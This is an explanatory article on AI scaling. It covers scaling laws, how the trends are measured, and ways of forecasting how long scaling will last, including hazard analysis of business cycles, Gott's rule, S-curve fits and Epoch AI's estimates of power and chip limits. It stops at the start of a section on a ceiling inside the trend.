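# Measuring the state of AI progress or forecasting how long scaling will last

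## Two questions about the scaling of AI

In artificial intelligence (AI), scaling means improving systems by increasing the computing power, data and money used to build and run them. These systems are mostly large language models, which developers first train to predict text, using an enormous sample of it, and then train further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Since about 2019, each new generation of models has generally needed far more computation than the last and been more capable. Many forecasts about AI, including dates for human-level systems and estimates of future electricity demand, depend on how much longer scaling will continue.

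### What a scaling law states

Developers track a language model's training by its loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell along a power law in model size, in data and in computing power (compute, for short), so long as a shortage of the other two did not get in the way. For compute, spent in the best proportions, they fitted

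$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where *C* is the compute and *C*₀ a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next 11% takes another factor of ten. Halving the loss would take a factor of two to the twentieth power, roughly a million. Equal gains need multiplied inputs.

The formula cannot hold all the way down. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend at the upper end of their range, but they noted that performance must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Later versions therefore include a floor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the results of more than 400 training runs to

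$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The middle term is the loss added by limited model size, and the last is the loss added by limited data. A developer who adds parameters without adding data shrinks only the middle term, and soon gains little. Even increasing both in balance reduces only the loss above *E*, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that when the exponents are small, large multiplications of compute may reduce the loss only modestly.

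The two papers give different rules for dividing a larger compute budget between model size and data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset 1.8 times larger, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by a factor of about 3.2. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size that was trained on only 300 billion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The earlier trend had held over many orders of magnitude, yet developers who used it to plan larger models divided their compute poorly. The newer rule also increased the demand for text, since a hundredfold increase in compute calls for about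 ten times the data.

These formulas relate loss to inputs, not to time, so the yearly rate of improvement depends on how fast the inputs grow. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, a fivefold yearly increase in compute would lower the loss by about 8% a year, and a twofold increase by about 3%. How long scaling will last therefore depends on how long developers can keep multiplying the inputs and how far the curve holds beyond the range in which researchers fitted it.

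### Five trends with one name

Writers on AI use "scaling" for at least five series that need not move together.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per training token, which gives about 6 × 10²³ for the language model Chinchilla. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models (the most advanced at any date) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

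Total installed compute is the capacity of all the AI chips in the world, whether they train models, run experiments or serve customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which train the best-known models, together used only 20 to 30% of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

Spending is the money that companies put into chips, data centres and rented computing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that compute spending is rising about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI. Compute grows faster than spending because chips improve. On the dashboard's figures, the cost of training grows about 3.5-fold a year and the performance that a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold. Together, those rates multiply to a little over fivefold a year, close to the growth of training compute. If performance per dollar stopped improving, the same growth in spending would increase compute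 only 3.5-fold a year.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes it as reaching the same capabilities with less computation, through better algorithms, data and training techniques. Chinchilla is an example, since it outperformed Gopher with the same amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls sixfold a year, but its estimates range from no reduction to fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a narrower range of twofold to sixfold. Estimates are difficult partly because the gain depends on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured a total gain of only about eightfold in small models, compared with an earlier estimate for the field of 22,000-fold over ten years. At large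 scale, most of the gain came from the move to the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. A single yearly rate is therefore a rough summary of a few large improvements, whose benefit depends on how much compute a developer has.

Measured capability is how well models do on tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI anchors the scale by setting the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

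Two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.5 (February) and GPT-5 (August), show how far these series can diverge. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train, the first such reversal in the GPT line. Yet GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, with a 90% interval from 134.9 to 139.4. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute also rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

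Pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, had usually taken about a hundred times as much compute as post-training, the later stage in which developers shape the model's behaviour. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training far more productive by teaching models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let developers get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute, so OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

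In August 2025, the capability index and the research budget were still rising, but the training compute of OpenAI's flagship models had fallen, which on its own would have suggested that scaling had reversed. The trend in training compute also depends on which models are counted. The largest training runs were growing fivefold a year, but most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. When a large model generates training data for a smaller one, nobody has settled whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger model.

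### Duration questions and state questions

A duration question asks how much longer a trend will continue. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* grants that every exponential trend eventually flattens, then asks, "How much longer?" *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) asks when growth in the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic will start to slow, if it ever does. That revenue went from a yearly rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August.

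One question about scaling itself is how many more years the training compute of frontier language models will grow about fivefold a year. Settling it would require deciding in advance which models count and what counts as an end, for instance growth below 2.5-fold in two successive years, and then waiting. Current evidence can make some answers more likely than others but can't settle the question, and informed people interpret that evidence differently. Epoch AI's dashboard says the main trends appear set to continue through 2030, while Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will expand in steps, checking the returns at each, and that the steps are getting longer.

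A state question is about where AI progress stands now or stood at some recent date. A state indicator is a measure that helps to answer such a question without assuming when the trend will end. The title of Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a state question, because existing data could answer it. Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to the earlier data for each of four capability measures, then scored each curve on how well it predicted the later data. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines described those three best, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the line for other models.

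The fourth measure, a set of programming problems on which models get only five attempts, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. The other three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. The finding of acceleration is therefore solid for those fields but may not hold in others.

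People also don't always agree about the current state of AI progress. In December 2024, after press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into trouble with their next models, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that reasonable people could differ even on whether progress had already slowed, because capability depends so much on how it is measured. Epoch AI later judged that the faster trend had begun that September.

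The two kinds of question also depend on each other. To say that a trend has ended, we must measure it before and after. You and Bye write that revenue growth may already have slowed during 2026, but that the reported dates and figures are too uncertain to tell. Until such figures improve, forecasts of when growth will slow cannot be scored reliably.

### Terms from the study of business cycles

For about a century, economists have asked when the current period of economic growth will end and whether it has already ended. Their vocabulary is useful for asking the same questions about AI scaling.

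A recession is a period in which activity falls markedly across most of an economy for more than a few months. It runs from a peak in activity to the trough that follows. In the United States, a committee of economists sets both dates afterwards. An expansion runs from a trough to the next peak. American expansions since the Second World War have lasted from one year to more than ten.

Economists sort indicators by whether they turn before, with, or after a reference series, the agreed measure or group of measures whose turning points economists want to date or predict.

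- A leading indicator tends to turn before the reference series. Permits to build new houses are an example, since builders apply for them well before they hire workers and buy materials.
- A coincident indicator turns at about the same time. Employment and industrial production belong here, and they help to show what phase the economy is in now.
- A lagging indicator turns afterwards, as the average length of a spell of unemployment does. It is useless as a warning, but it can confirm that an apparent turn was real.

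Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on the reference series. Orders for AI chips lead installed compute, because the chips have yet to arrive, but they lag the spending plans behind them. Writers on AI tend to use "leading indicator" more loosely. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, for example, proposes several to distinguish early from late arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work. Economists can check a proposed leading indicator against a list of past recessions, but AI has no comparable list, so calling an AI indicator "leading" expresses an expectation about what will change first.

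The turning points of interest in AI have also, so far, been shifts between faster and slower growth, unlike recessions. A recession is a fall in the level of economic activity, whereas AI's main series have mostly slowed without falling. For example, Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

### The case for state indicators

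The argument for watching the present state of AI in preference to forecasting how long scaling will last has three premises.

**Premise 1:** The remaining life of a trend cannot be forecast usefully.

**Premise 2:** The present state can be measured reliably and in time.

**Premise 3:** Knowing the state improves decisions more than a duration forecast does.

The premise about forecasting includes the word "usefully" because anyone can name a date or a very wide range. A useful forecast has to beat a simple guess and be narrow enough to change what somebody does. Narayanan and colleagues come close to asserting the premise when they write that it is impossible to predict whether progress in capabilities will slow. Astral Codex Ten disagrees, and suggests estimating how long the trend will last by understanding the process that drives it or, failing that, by reasoning from how long it has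 already lasted.

The premise about measurement requires measures to be both accurate and timely, and a measure can be one without the other. Epoch AI's study of acceleration was careful, but it came out in April 2026, nineteen months after the first reasoning models. With a delay that long, even an accurate indicator may be of little use to a regulator, though it may still serve historians well.

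The premise about decisions is a comparison, so it could hold even if duration forecasts had some value. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) lean towards it in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They would ask how to prepare for a range of futures instead of when AGI will arrive, and they would tie reassessments to observable triggers, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. But they still see a use for forecasting, because they hold that trends in compute and investment have real predictive value.

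Whether a decision calls for measuring current AI progress or forecasting how long scaling will last depends largely on how long the decision takes to have its effect. A government that can tighten a rule within weeks of a trigger may need little more than a good measurement of current progress. A very large data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's figures, so a company that starts one today is relying on a forecast of demand two years from now, even if it never writes that forecast down.

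## Can the remaining life of a trend be estimated from its past?

The most readily available evidence for how long AI scaling will last is the trend's own history, specifically its age and the shape of its curve so far. Researchers have tried both on recessions, epidemics and the cost of manufactured goods.

### Hazard and age

Suppose we had a large collection of trends that had all run their course. The survival function, *S*(*t*), is the share of them that lasted at least *t* years. The hazard, *h*(*t*), is the chance that a trend ends in the next year, given that it has lasted until now:

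$$h(t) = \frac{S(t) - S(t+1)}{S(t)}$$

A trend of age *t* has a chance of *S*(*t* + *k*)/*S*(*t*) of lasting another *k* years. If the hazard *h* is the same every year, *S*(*t*) equals (1 − *h*) to the power *t*, and the ratio reduces to (1 − *h*) to the power *k*, which doesn't depend on the trend's age. With a hazard of 10% a year, the chance of lasting five more years is 0.9⁵, or 59%, whether the trend is two years old or forty.

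A trend's age helps predict its remaining life only when there is duration dependence, meaning a hazard that rises or falls as the trend gets older. Human mortality has a rising hazard. *Will the Economic Recovery Die of Old Age?* (Rudebusch, 2016) gives the chance of dying within a year as 0.5% for a 50-year-old American man and 17% for a 90-year-old. For new businesses, the hazard tends to fall with age, since many fail early. The average hazard can also fall when no individual trend becomes more durable. If some trends have a high constant hazard and others a low one, those with the high hazard tend to end first, which lowers the average among the survivors.

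### The evidence from economic expansions

Estimating a hazard requires many completed cases. Business-cycle research has more of them than AI does, though still not many. In *A Nonparametric Investigation of Duration Dependence in the American Business Cycle*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1990) tested the hypothesis that an expansion's chance of ending does not depend on its age, using methods that assume no particular shape for the hazard. They found some evidence against the hypothesis for expansions before the Second World War, but little for those after it.

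Diebold, Rudebusch and Sichel (1993), in *Further Evidence on Business-Cycle Duration Dependence*, estimated how an economic expansion's chance of ending changes with its age. They used National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) dates for 21 American expansions from 1854 to 1938 and nine from 1945 onwards. In the prewar sample, the chance that an expansion would end in the next month rose from 3% to 25% after fifty months. If age made no difference, an increase that steep would occur in about one in a thousand samples. In the postwar sample, the monthly chance rose only from 2% to 3% over 96 months, and an increase that steep would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Prewar expansions in France, Germany and Britain also became more likely to end as they aged.

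Rudebusch later updated the postwar estimate, using eleven completed expansions and the one that had begun in 2009. He fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard model in which the hazard is proportional to age raised to the power *k* − 1, so it is flat if *k* is 1 and rises with age if *k* is greater. He estimated that a 50-month-old expansion had a 2% chance of ending in the next month and about a 23% chance of ending within a year. He could not reject a flat hazard, and he concluded that the expansion then under way was no more likely to end just because it was nearly seven years old. The expansion lasted another four years, until the pandemic.

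Portier and Beaudry (2019), in *Duration Dependence in US Expansions*, reached a different conclusion from nearly the same data. They fitted the same distribution to quarterly records up to January 2019 and estimated *k* at 1.70, with a 95% interval of 1.05 to 2.75, which just excludes a flat hazard. They also asked how likely a recession is within the next year or two, a more practical question than Rudebusch's.

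| Age of the expansion | Chance of a recession within one year | Within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 16% | 31% |
| 5 years | 23% | 42% |
| 7.5 years | 29% | 50% |
| 10 years | 33% | 57% |

An estimate made directly from the observed lengths of expansions, without the Weibull formula, showed that the risk of a recession stayed fairly flat until an expansion was about six years old and then rose steeply. The chance of a recession within a year almost tripled between ages six and nine.

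The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Portier and Beaudry's fitted curve implies that the monthly chance of an expansion ending rises from about 1.2% at two and a half years to 3.3% at ten. That is nearly a threefold increase, though it looks flat beside the much steeper prewar curve. It is harder to say how much of the increase is real. The NBER does not recognise very short expansions, so the hazard in the first months is zero by definition. Rudebusch allowed for this, but the formula in Portier and Beaudry's appendix does not, which probably exaggerates the rise. The steep part of their second estimate also depends on very few cases, because only three completed postwar expansions had lasted longer than 25 quarters. They acknowledge this limitation about their data in general.

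The hazard itself also changed, which is a more serious problem for a forecaster. If an expansion has a 25% chance of ending each month, its chance of lasting another 56 months is less than one in a million. The expansion of the 1960s lasted that long after its fiftieth month, continuing to its 106th. Rudebusch attributes the change mainly to the federal government's active efforts to stabilise the economy after 1946, and partly to the growth of services. Diebold (2016), in *Hazard Functions for U.S. Expansions*, says luck may have played a part but doubts that it alone could explain so large a difference. Economists could notice the change because they had dozens of finished expansions to compare, whereas AI scaling is a single trend that has not finished.

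### Gott's rule

*Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993) proposes a rule for estimating how long something will last from its age, without data on other cases. Gott, an astrophysicist, traces the idea to a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He saw no reason to think he had come at a special moment in the Wall's history, so there was a 50% chance that his visit fell in the middle half of its life. In that case, the Wall would stand for between a third and three times its current age again, or another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down twenty years after his visit.

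The visit has a 95% chance of falling between the first and last 2.5% of the life. At the start of that range, 1/40 of the life has passed and 39/40 remains, and at the end these proportions are reversed. With 95% confidence, then, the future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. More generally, the chance that the future lasts at least *Y* times as long as the past is 1/(1 + *Y*).

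The rapid growth of training compute is about 16 years old, if we count from the rise of deep learning around 2010. By Gott's rule, it will last between 0.4 and 624 more years. If we count only the fivefold yearly growth for frontier language models since 2020, the range is about eight weeks to 234 years. These ranges rule out very little, and they depend on a starting date that people can reasonably dispute.

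These predictions are, however, right about as often as they should be, provided that the sampling assumption holds, which is that the observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in the life of the thing observed. The main test in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) covers the 313 heads of state and government in office on the day Gott's original article appeared. Assuming that none of them would stay in office past the age of 100, the outcome was settled for 312, and the rule was right about 295 of those, or 94.6%. Of 44 New York plays and musicals running that day, 40 had closed, all within their predicted ranges.

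In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) accepts that the rule works for a random draw from a mixed sample. He objects to using it for a particular case whose age is known. About half the people at a baseball game are in the first half of their lives, but a 60-year-old in the crowd does not have an even chance of reaching 120. Once we know the age, the correct calculation is the ratio of survival functions given earlier. That ratio agrees with Gott's rule only if *S*(*t*) is proportional to 1/*t*, which means assuming that the thing has no typical lifespan or other identifiable timescale.

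In 1999 Caves listed the 24 dogs that belonged to members of his university department and picked the six that were over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 a dog, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not. Gott declined, arguing that the rule applies to a dog chosen at random, which a selection of the oldest is not. All six dogs had died by 2008. Gott is right about sampling, but his restriction removes most of the rule's use for forecasting AI scaling, because the forecaster is asking about one particular trend of known age.

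Gott also says that he would not use the rule at a wedding, because guests are there to see a marriage begin. People who ask how long AI scaling will last may be in a similar position, since many ask only because the trend has recently become spectacular. Extra knowledge, when available, narrows the range. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, Gott's rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. An estimate that used term limits, elections and the fates of earlier presidents gave him between 226 and 2,796 more days, and he served 2,795.

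As a forecast for a single trend, Gott's rule is equivalent to a hazard that falls with age. A trend that has lasted *t* years has a 1/(*t* + 1) chance of ending in the next year. The table shows the chance of lasting five more years under Gott's rule, under a constant hazard, and under a hazard that starts at zero and rises by one percentage point for each year of age.

| Age of the trend | Constant hazard of 10% | Gott's rule | Rising hazard |
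|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 59% | 50% | 70% |
| 16 years | 59% | 76% | 37% |
| 40 years | 59% | 89% | 7% |

For a 16-year-old trend, the estimates range from 37% to 76%, and we can't tell from its survival so far which column to use. Surviving to that age would be unsurprising under either hazard, since 19% of trends reach it under the constant hazard and 28% under the rising one. Choosing between them requires knowledge of what drives the trend or a set of comparable trends that have ended.

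### Fitting an S-curve

The shape of a series might be more informative than its age. Growth that runs into a limit often follows a logistic curve, also known as an S-curve:

$$x(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

*K* is the ceiling, *r* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the midpoint, when the series reaches half its ceiling. Well before the midpoint, the curve is almost the same as the exponential

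$$y(t) = K e^{r(t-t_0)}$$

Dividing the logistic by the exponential shows how far apart they are:

$$\frac{x(t)}{y(t)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{r(t-t_0)}} = 1 - \frac{x(t)}{K}$$

A logistic series falls below its early exponential by a fraction equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. A series at 1% of its ceiling is 1% below the exponential. If the ceiling were ten times as high, the series would be 0.1% below. Few AI series are accurate enough to distinguish those two cases.

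Suppose the measurements are uncertain by 20% and the series grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent growth in the computing power of AI chips sold. The shortfall reaches 20% when the series reaches a fifth of its ceiling, which happens ln 4/ln 2.5 years, or about 18 months, before the midpoint. For a series that grows fivefold a year, it happens ten months before the midpoint. Many observations together could reveal a smaller shortfall than any single one, but the forecaster also has to estimate the original growth rate from the same data, and a slightly lower estimate will hide much of an early slowdown.

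When a trend grows as fast as 2.5-fold a year, a ceiling ten times higher delays its midpoint by only two and a half years. An independent estimate of the ceiling could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten and still give a usable date, which is why some forecasters start from physical limits instead of the curve.

Simulations confirm that the ceiling is hard to estimate early. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, ran some 35,000 fits on artificial data. When the data covered at least half the curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling was below 20% with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, puts the confidence at 95% for the same conditions. These results can reassure a forecaster only if the series is known to be logistic and has already reached its halfway point.

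Modis, who by his own estimate had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves to real data, adds that the fits are biased towards low ceilings, with the curve flattening as early as the data permit. He tried to correct for this by favouring the fit with the highest ceiling, but his forecast of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. The forecast also depends on which series is fitted. A logistic fitted to Microsoft's quarterly revenue gave a very different forecast from one fitted to its cumulative revenue, and Modis says that choosing between them requires judging whether the company is a passing phenomenon. A forecaster of AI hardware would face the same choice between quarterly chip sales and total installed compute.

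Even a visible bend may not lead to a ceiling. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Predictability* with a model of COVID-19 in which a lockdown moves people out of the virus's reach. A strong lockdown makes infections peak and decline, while a weak one bends the curve for a while before exponential growth resumes at a slower rate. The two cases look alike during the bend. When they fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, it matched the past well but gave only a 26% chance that infections would peak under the measures then in force. The peak came around 18 April, after the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March.

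Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise on complete, error-free data they had generated from the model itself, and small differences in the fitted parameters still produced widely different forecasts. Growth in AI chip sales slowed after 2023 and then continued at a steady pace. Someone who fitted a logistic curve during the slowdown could easily have concluded that sales were nearing a ceiling.

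### Moore's law and what counts as its end

People have been predicting the end of Moore's law for decades. In 1965 Gordon Moore projected that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. That change could count as the end of the original trend or as a correction to it, depending on how strictly we read the 1965 projection.

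Later predictions ran into the same difficulty. In 2013 Robert Colwell, a former Intel chip designer then at the American defence research agency DARPA, said that 2020 was the earliest Moore's law might be dead, and that he could be persuaded of 2022. In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared it dead, and within days Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, insisted it was alive. Huang was talking about how much performance a given price buys, and Gelsinger about how many transistors engineers can put in one package. Colwell's forecast looks good on Huang's definition but premature on Gelsinger's. If the law is instead defined by processor clock speeds, it ended in about 2005, when heat stopped manufacturers from raising them much further.

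The rates differ between definitions too. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, mention a doubling every two years for transistor counts and every 18 months for computing speed. In their data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year over nearly four decades. A forecast that "AI scaling" will end in a given year is open to the same dispute unless the forecaster specifies which of the several series called "AI scaling" is meant.

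### Extrapolation with error bands

Farmer and Lafond also tested a way of forecasting technology that names no end date. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here *μ* is the average yearly change and *n* is a random shock. Because each year's cost starts from the last, the shocks accumulate. In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error of a forecast made *τ* years ahead, from *m* past yearly changes, is proportional to

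$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in estimating *μ*. A forecaster can therefore calculate how wide the error band should be before knowing the outcome.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources, computer hardware and household goods. For each possible past date, they estimated the trend from the five yearly changes before it and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as predicted, and their spread matched the theory once Farmer and Lafond allowed the shocks in successive years to be correlated. Without that allowance, the predicted squared errors were too small by about half. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

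Their worked example is the price of solar panels, which had been falling by about 10% a year. They expected the fall to continue until 2030 but gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. The forecast does not require an estimate of when the trend will stop. Past interruptions and changes of direction are included in the historical forecast errors, so they widen the range of prices it predicts.

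This is good evidence that past trends can support useful forecasts, with two reservations. Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the correlation to match the errors they observed, so the close fit is partly a result of that choice. They also began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the middle of a trend doesn't know which group the technology will end up in. Forecasting from cumulative output instead of time doesn't avoid large errors either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the method with Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative output, and finds that when one goes badly wrong, the other usually does too, in the same direction.

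Of AI's trends, computing performance per dollar is the closest to Farmer and Lafond's data. It grows about 1.5-fold a year, which would make a fivefold gain over four years. If its yearly shocks were as large as those in the cost of transistors, and the forecaster had ten years of data, Farmer and Lafond's formula would give a 95% range from about 1.2-fold to 21-fold. That range is wide, but it is far more informative than Gott's rule, and a company planning a data centre could use it. The formula is less suited to the growth of AI spending, which depends on the decisions of a few companies and their investors. There is also no collection of similar spending booms, comparable to Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, from which to estimate the width of the range.

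## Forecasts from known limits

A forecaster who can identify the limit on a trend and estimate its size, even roughly, can calculate when the trend would reach it, without needing a collection of similar trends. For example, spending on AI has to come out of somebody's income or savings, and a training run can't use more chips than exist.

### Time to a ceiling

Suppose a series stands at *x* today and multiplies by *g* each year, while its ceiling stands at *K* and multiplies by *G*. The number of years until they meet is

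$$T = \frac{\ln(K/x)}{\ln g - \ln G}$$

Suppose a country spends 2% of its gross domestic product (GDP) on AI. If that spending grows 70% a year and GDP grows 5%, the share multiplies by 1.7/1.05, or 1.62, each year. It reaches 5% after ln 2.5/ln 1.62, or 1.9 years, and 10% after 3.3 years. Doubling the estimate of the largest share the country will spend delays the forecast date for reaching it by only 17 months.

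| Yearly growth of spending | Years until 5% of GDP | Years until 10% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.7 | 34.6 |
| 40% | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 70% | 1.9 | 3.3 |

If growth were only 10% a year, the same disagreement about the ceiling would shift the forecast by fifteen years. A rough estimate of the ceiling is therefore enough when a series grows fast. This is evidence against the premise that nobody can usefully forecast how much longer a trend will last.

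The date is much more sensitive to the growth rate, and the formula assumes that this rate stays constant until the ceiling is reached. If spending growth halved every year, from 70% to 35% and so on, the share would peak at about 4.8% of GDP and never reach 5%. A ceiling therefore gives only the latest date at which the present growth can end, and only if the ceiling doesn't move. Ceilings on supply often move, because scarcity raises prices and high prices pay for new power stations and factories. Developers can also find ways to use less of whatever is scarce.

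### Power, chips, data and delays

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a detailed August 2024 study by Epoch AI, estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030. The largest runs by then had used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and training compute was growing fourfold a year. Six more years of that growth would lead to about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI measured chips in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time.

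| Constraint | Conditions assumed for 2030 | Largest training run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
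| Latency | Signal delays typical of 2024 hardware | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the least familiar of these limits. During training, each batch of data has to pass through a model's layers in order, and at every layer the chips must exchange results, which takes at least about 110 microseconds. Larger batches would mean fewer passes, but beyond a certain size, increasing the batch further adds little to learning. A large enough model would therefore take more than nine months to train, however many chips its developer owned.

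Epoch AI expected power to limit scaling first, followed by chips. It estimated the power needed for a 2030 training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained on 16,000 H100s with a total demand of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as many operations. But Epoch AI also expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, simpler arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

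To estimate supply, it projected 90 gigawatts of American data centre capacity in 2030 and subtracted 60 for uses other than AI. It then assumed that the best-supplied company could use 26% of the remaining 30, or about 8 gigawatts, for one training run. The trend to 2030 looked feasible, but only by a thin margin.

The study gives no date for the end of the trend, and its ranges are too wide to support a precise one. On its central figures, the largest training run that the power supply would allow was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Actual training runs were growing fourfold a year, so they were gaining on that limit by a factor of only 1.6 a year. At that rate, a tenfold error in the limit moves the date when runs reach it by ln 10/ln 1.6, or nearly five years.

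More than two years later, parts of the study can be checked. Fourfold annual growth from the 2024 level implies a largest run of about 8 × 10²⁶ operations by August 2026. The largest known run in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ according to Epoch AI, but leading developers now seldom publish enough to calculate their training compute. *My picture of the present in AI* puts Anthropic's Mythos at about 10²⁷, assuming that 300 megawatts of chips ran for three months at 40% of their peak speed. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ for the largest models of 2026 and expects 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028. If those estimates are right, training compute is slightly ahead of the fourfold trend.

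The chip forecast has been accurate so far. Epoch AI expected production to grow by 30% to 100% a year and the speed of new chips by 44%, which together imply that new computing power would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. It has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown within that period, but they aren't statistically significant. Epoch AI also named advanced packaging (the step that joins processors to memory) and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks, and its *Data Insights* confirms that both limited production in 2025.

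The power ceiling was probably too low. It allowed the best-supplied company a third of 30 gigawatts, or about 10 gigawatts of AI capacity, in 2030. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, and OpenAI itself forecasts a low double-digit number of gigawatts for 2027. Some of that capacity is outside the United States, and the forecasts depend on data centres that aren't running yet. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that Stargate, OpenAI's largest building programme, had 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026, out of more than 9 projected for 2029. But the study behind the ceiling deliberately assumed that power supply would not outgrow the forecasts of utilities and analysts, and developers have since set out to exceed those forecasts.

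The trend also faltered in 2025, for reasons that forecasters could not have found by studying the four ceilings. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though power and chip production still allowed much larger runs. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, attributes the pause to companies having run out of chips until new data centres opened, and to researchers having found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

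### A ceiling inside the trend

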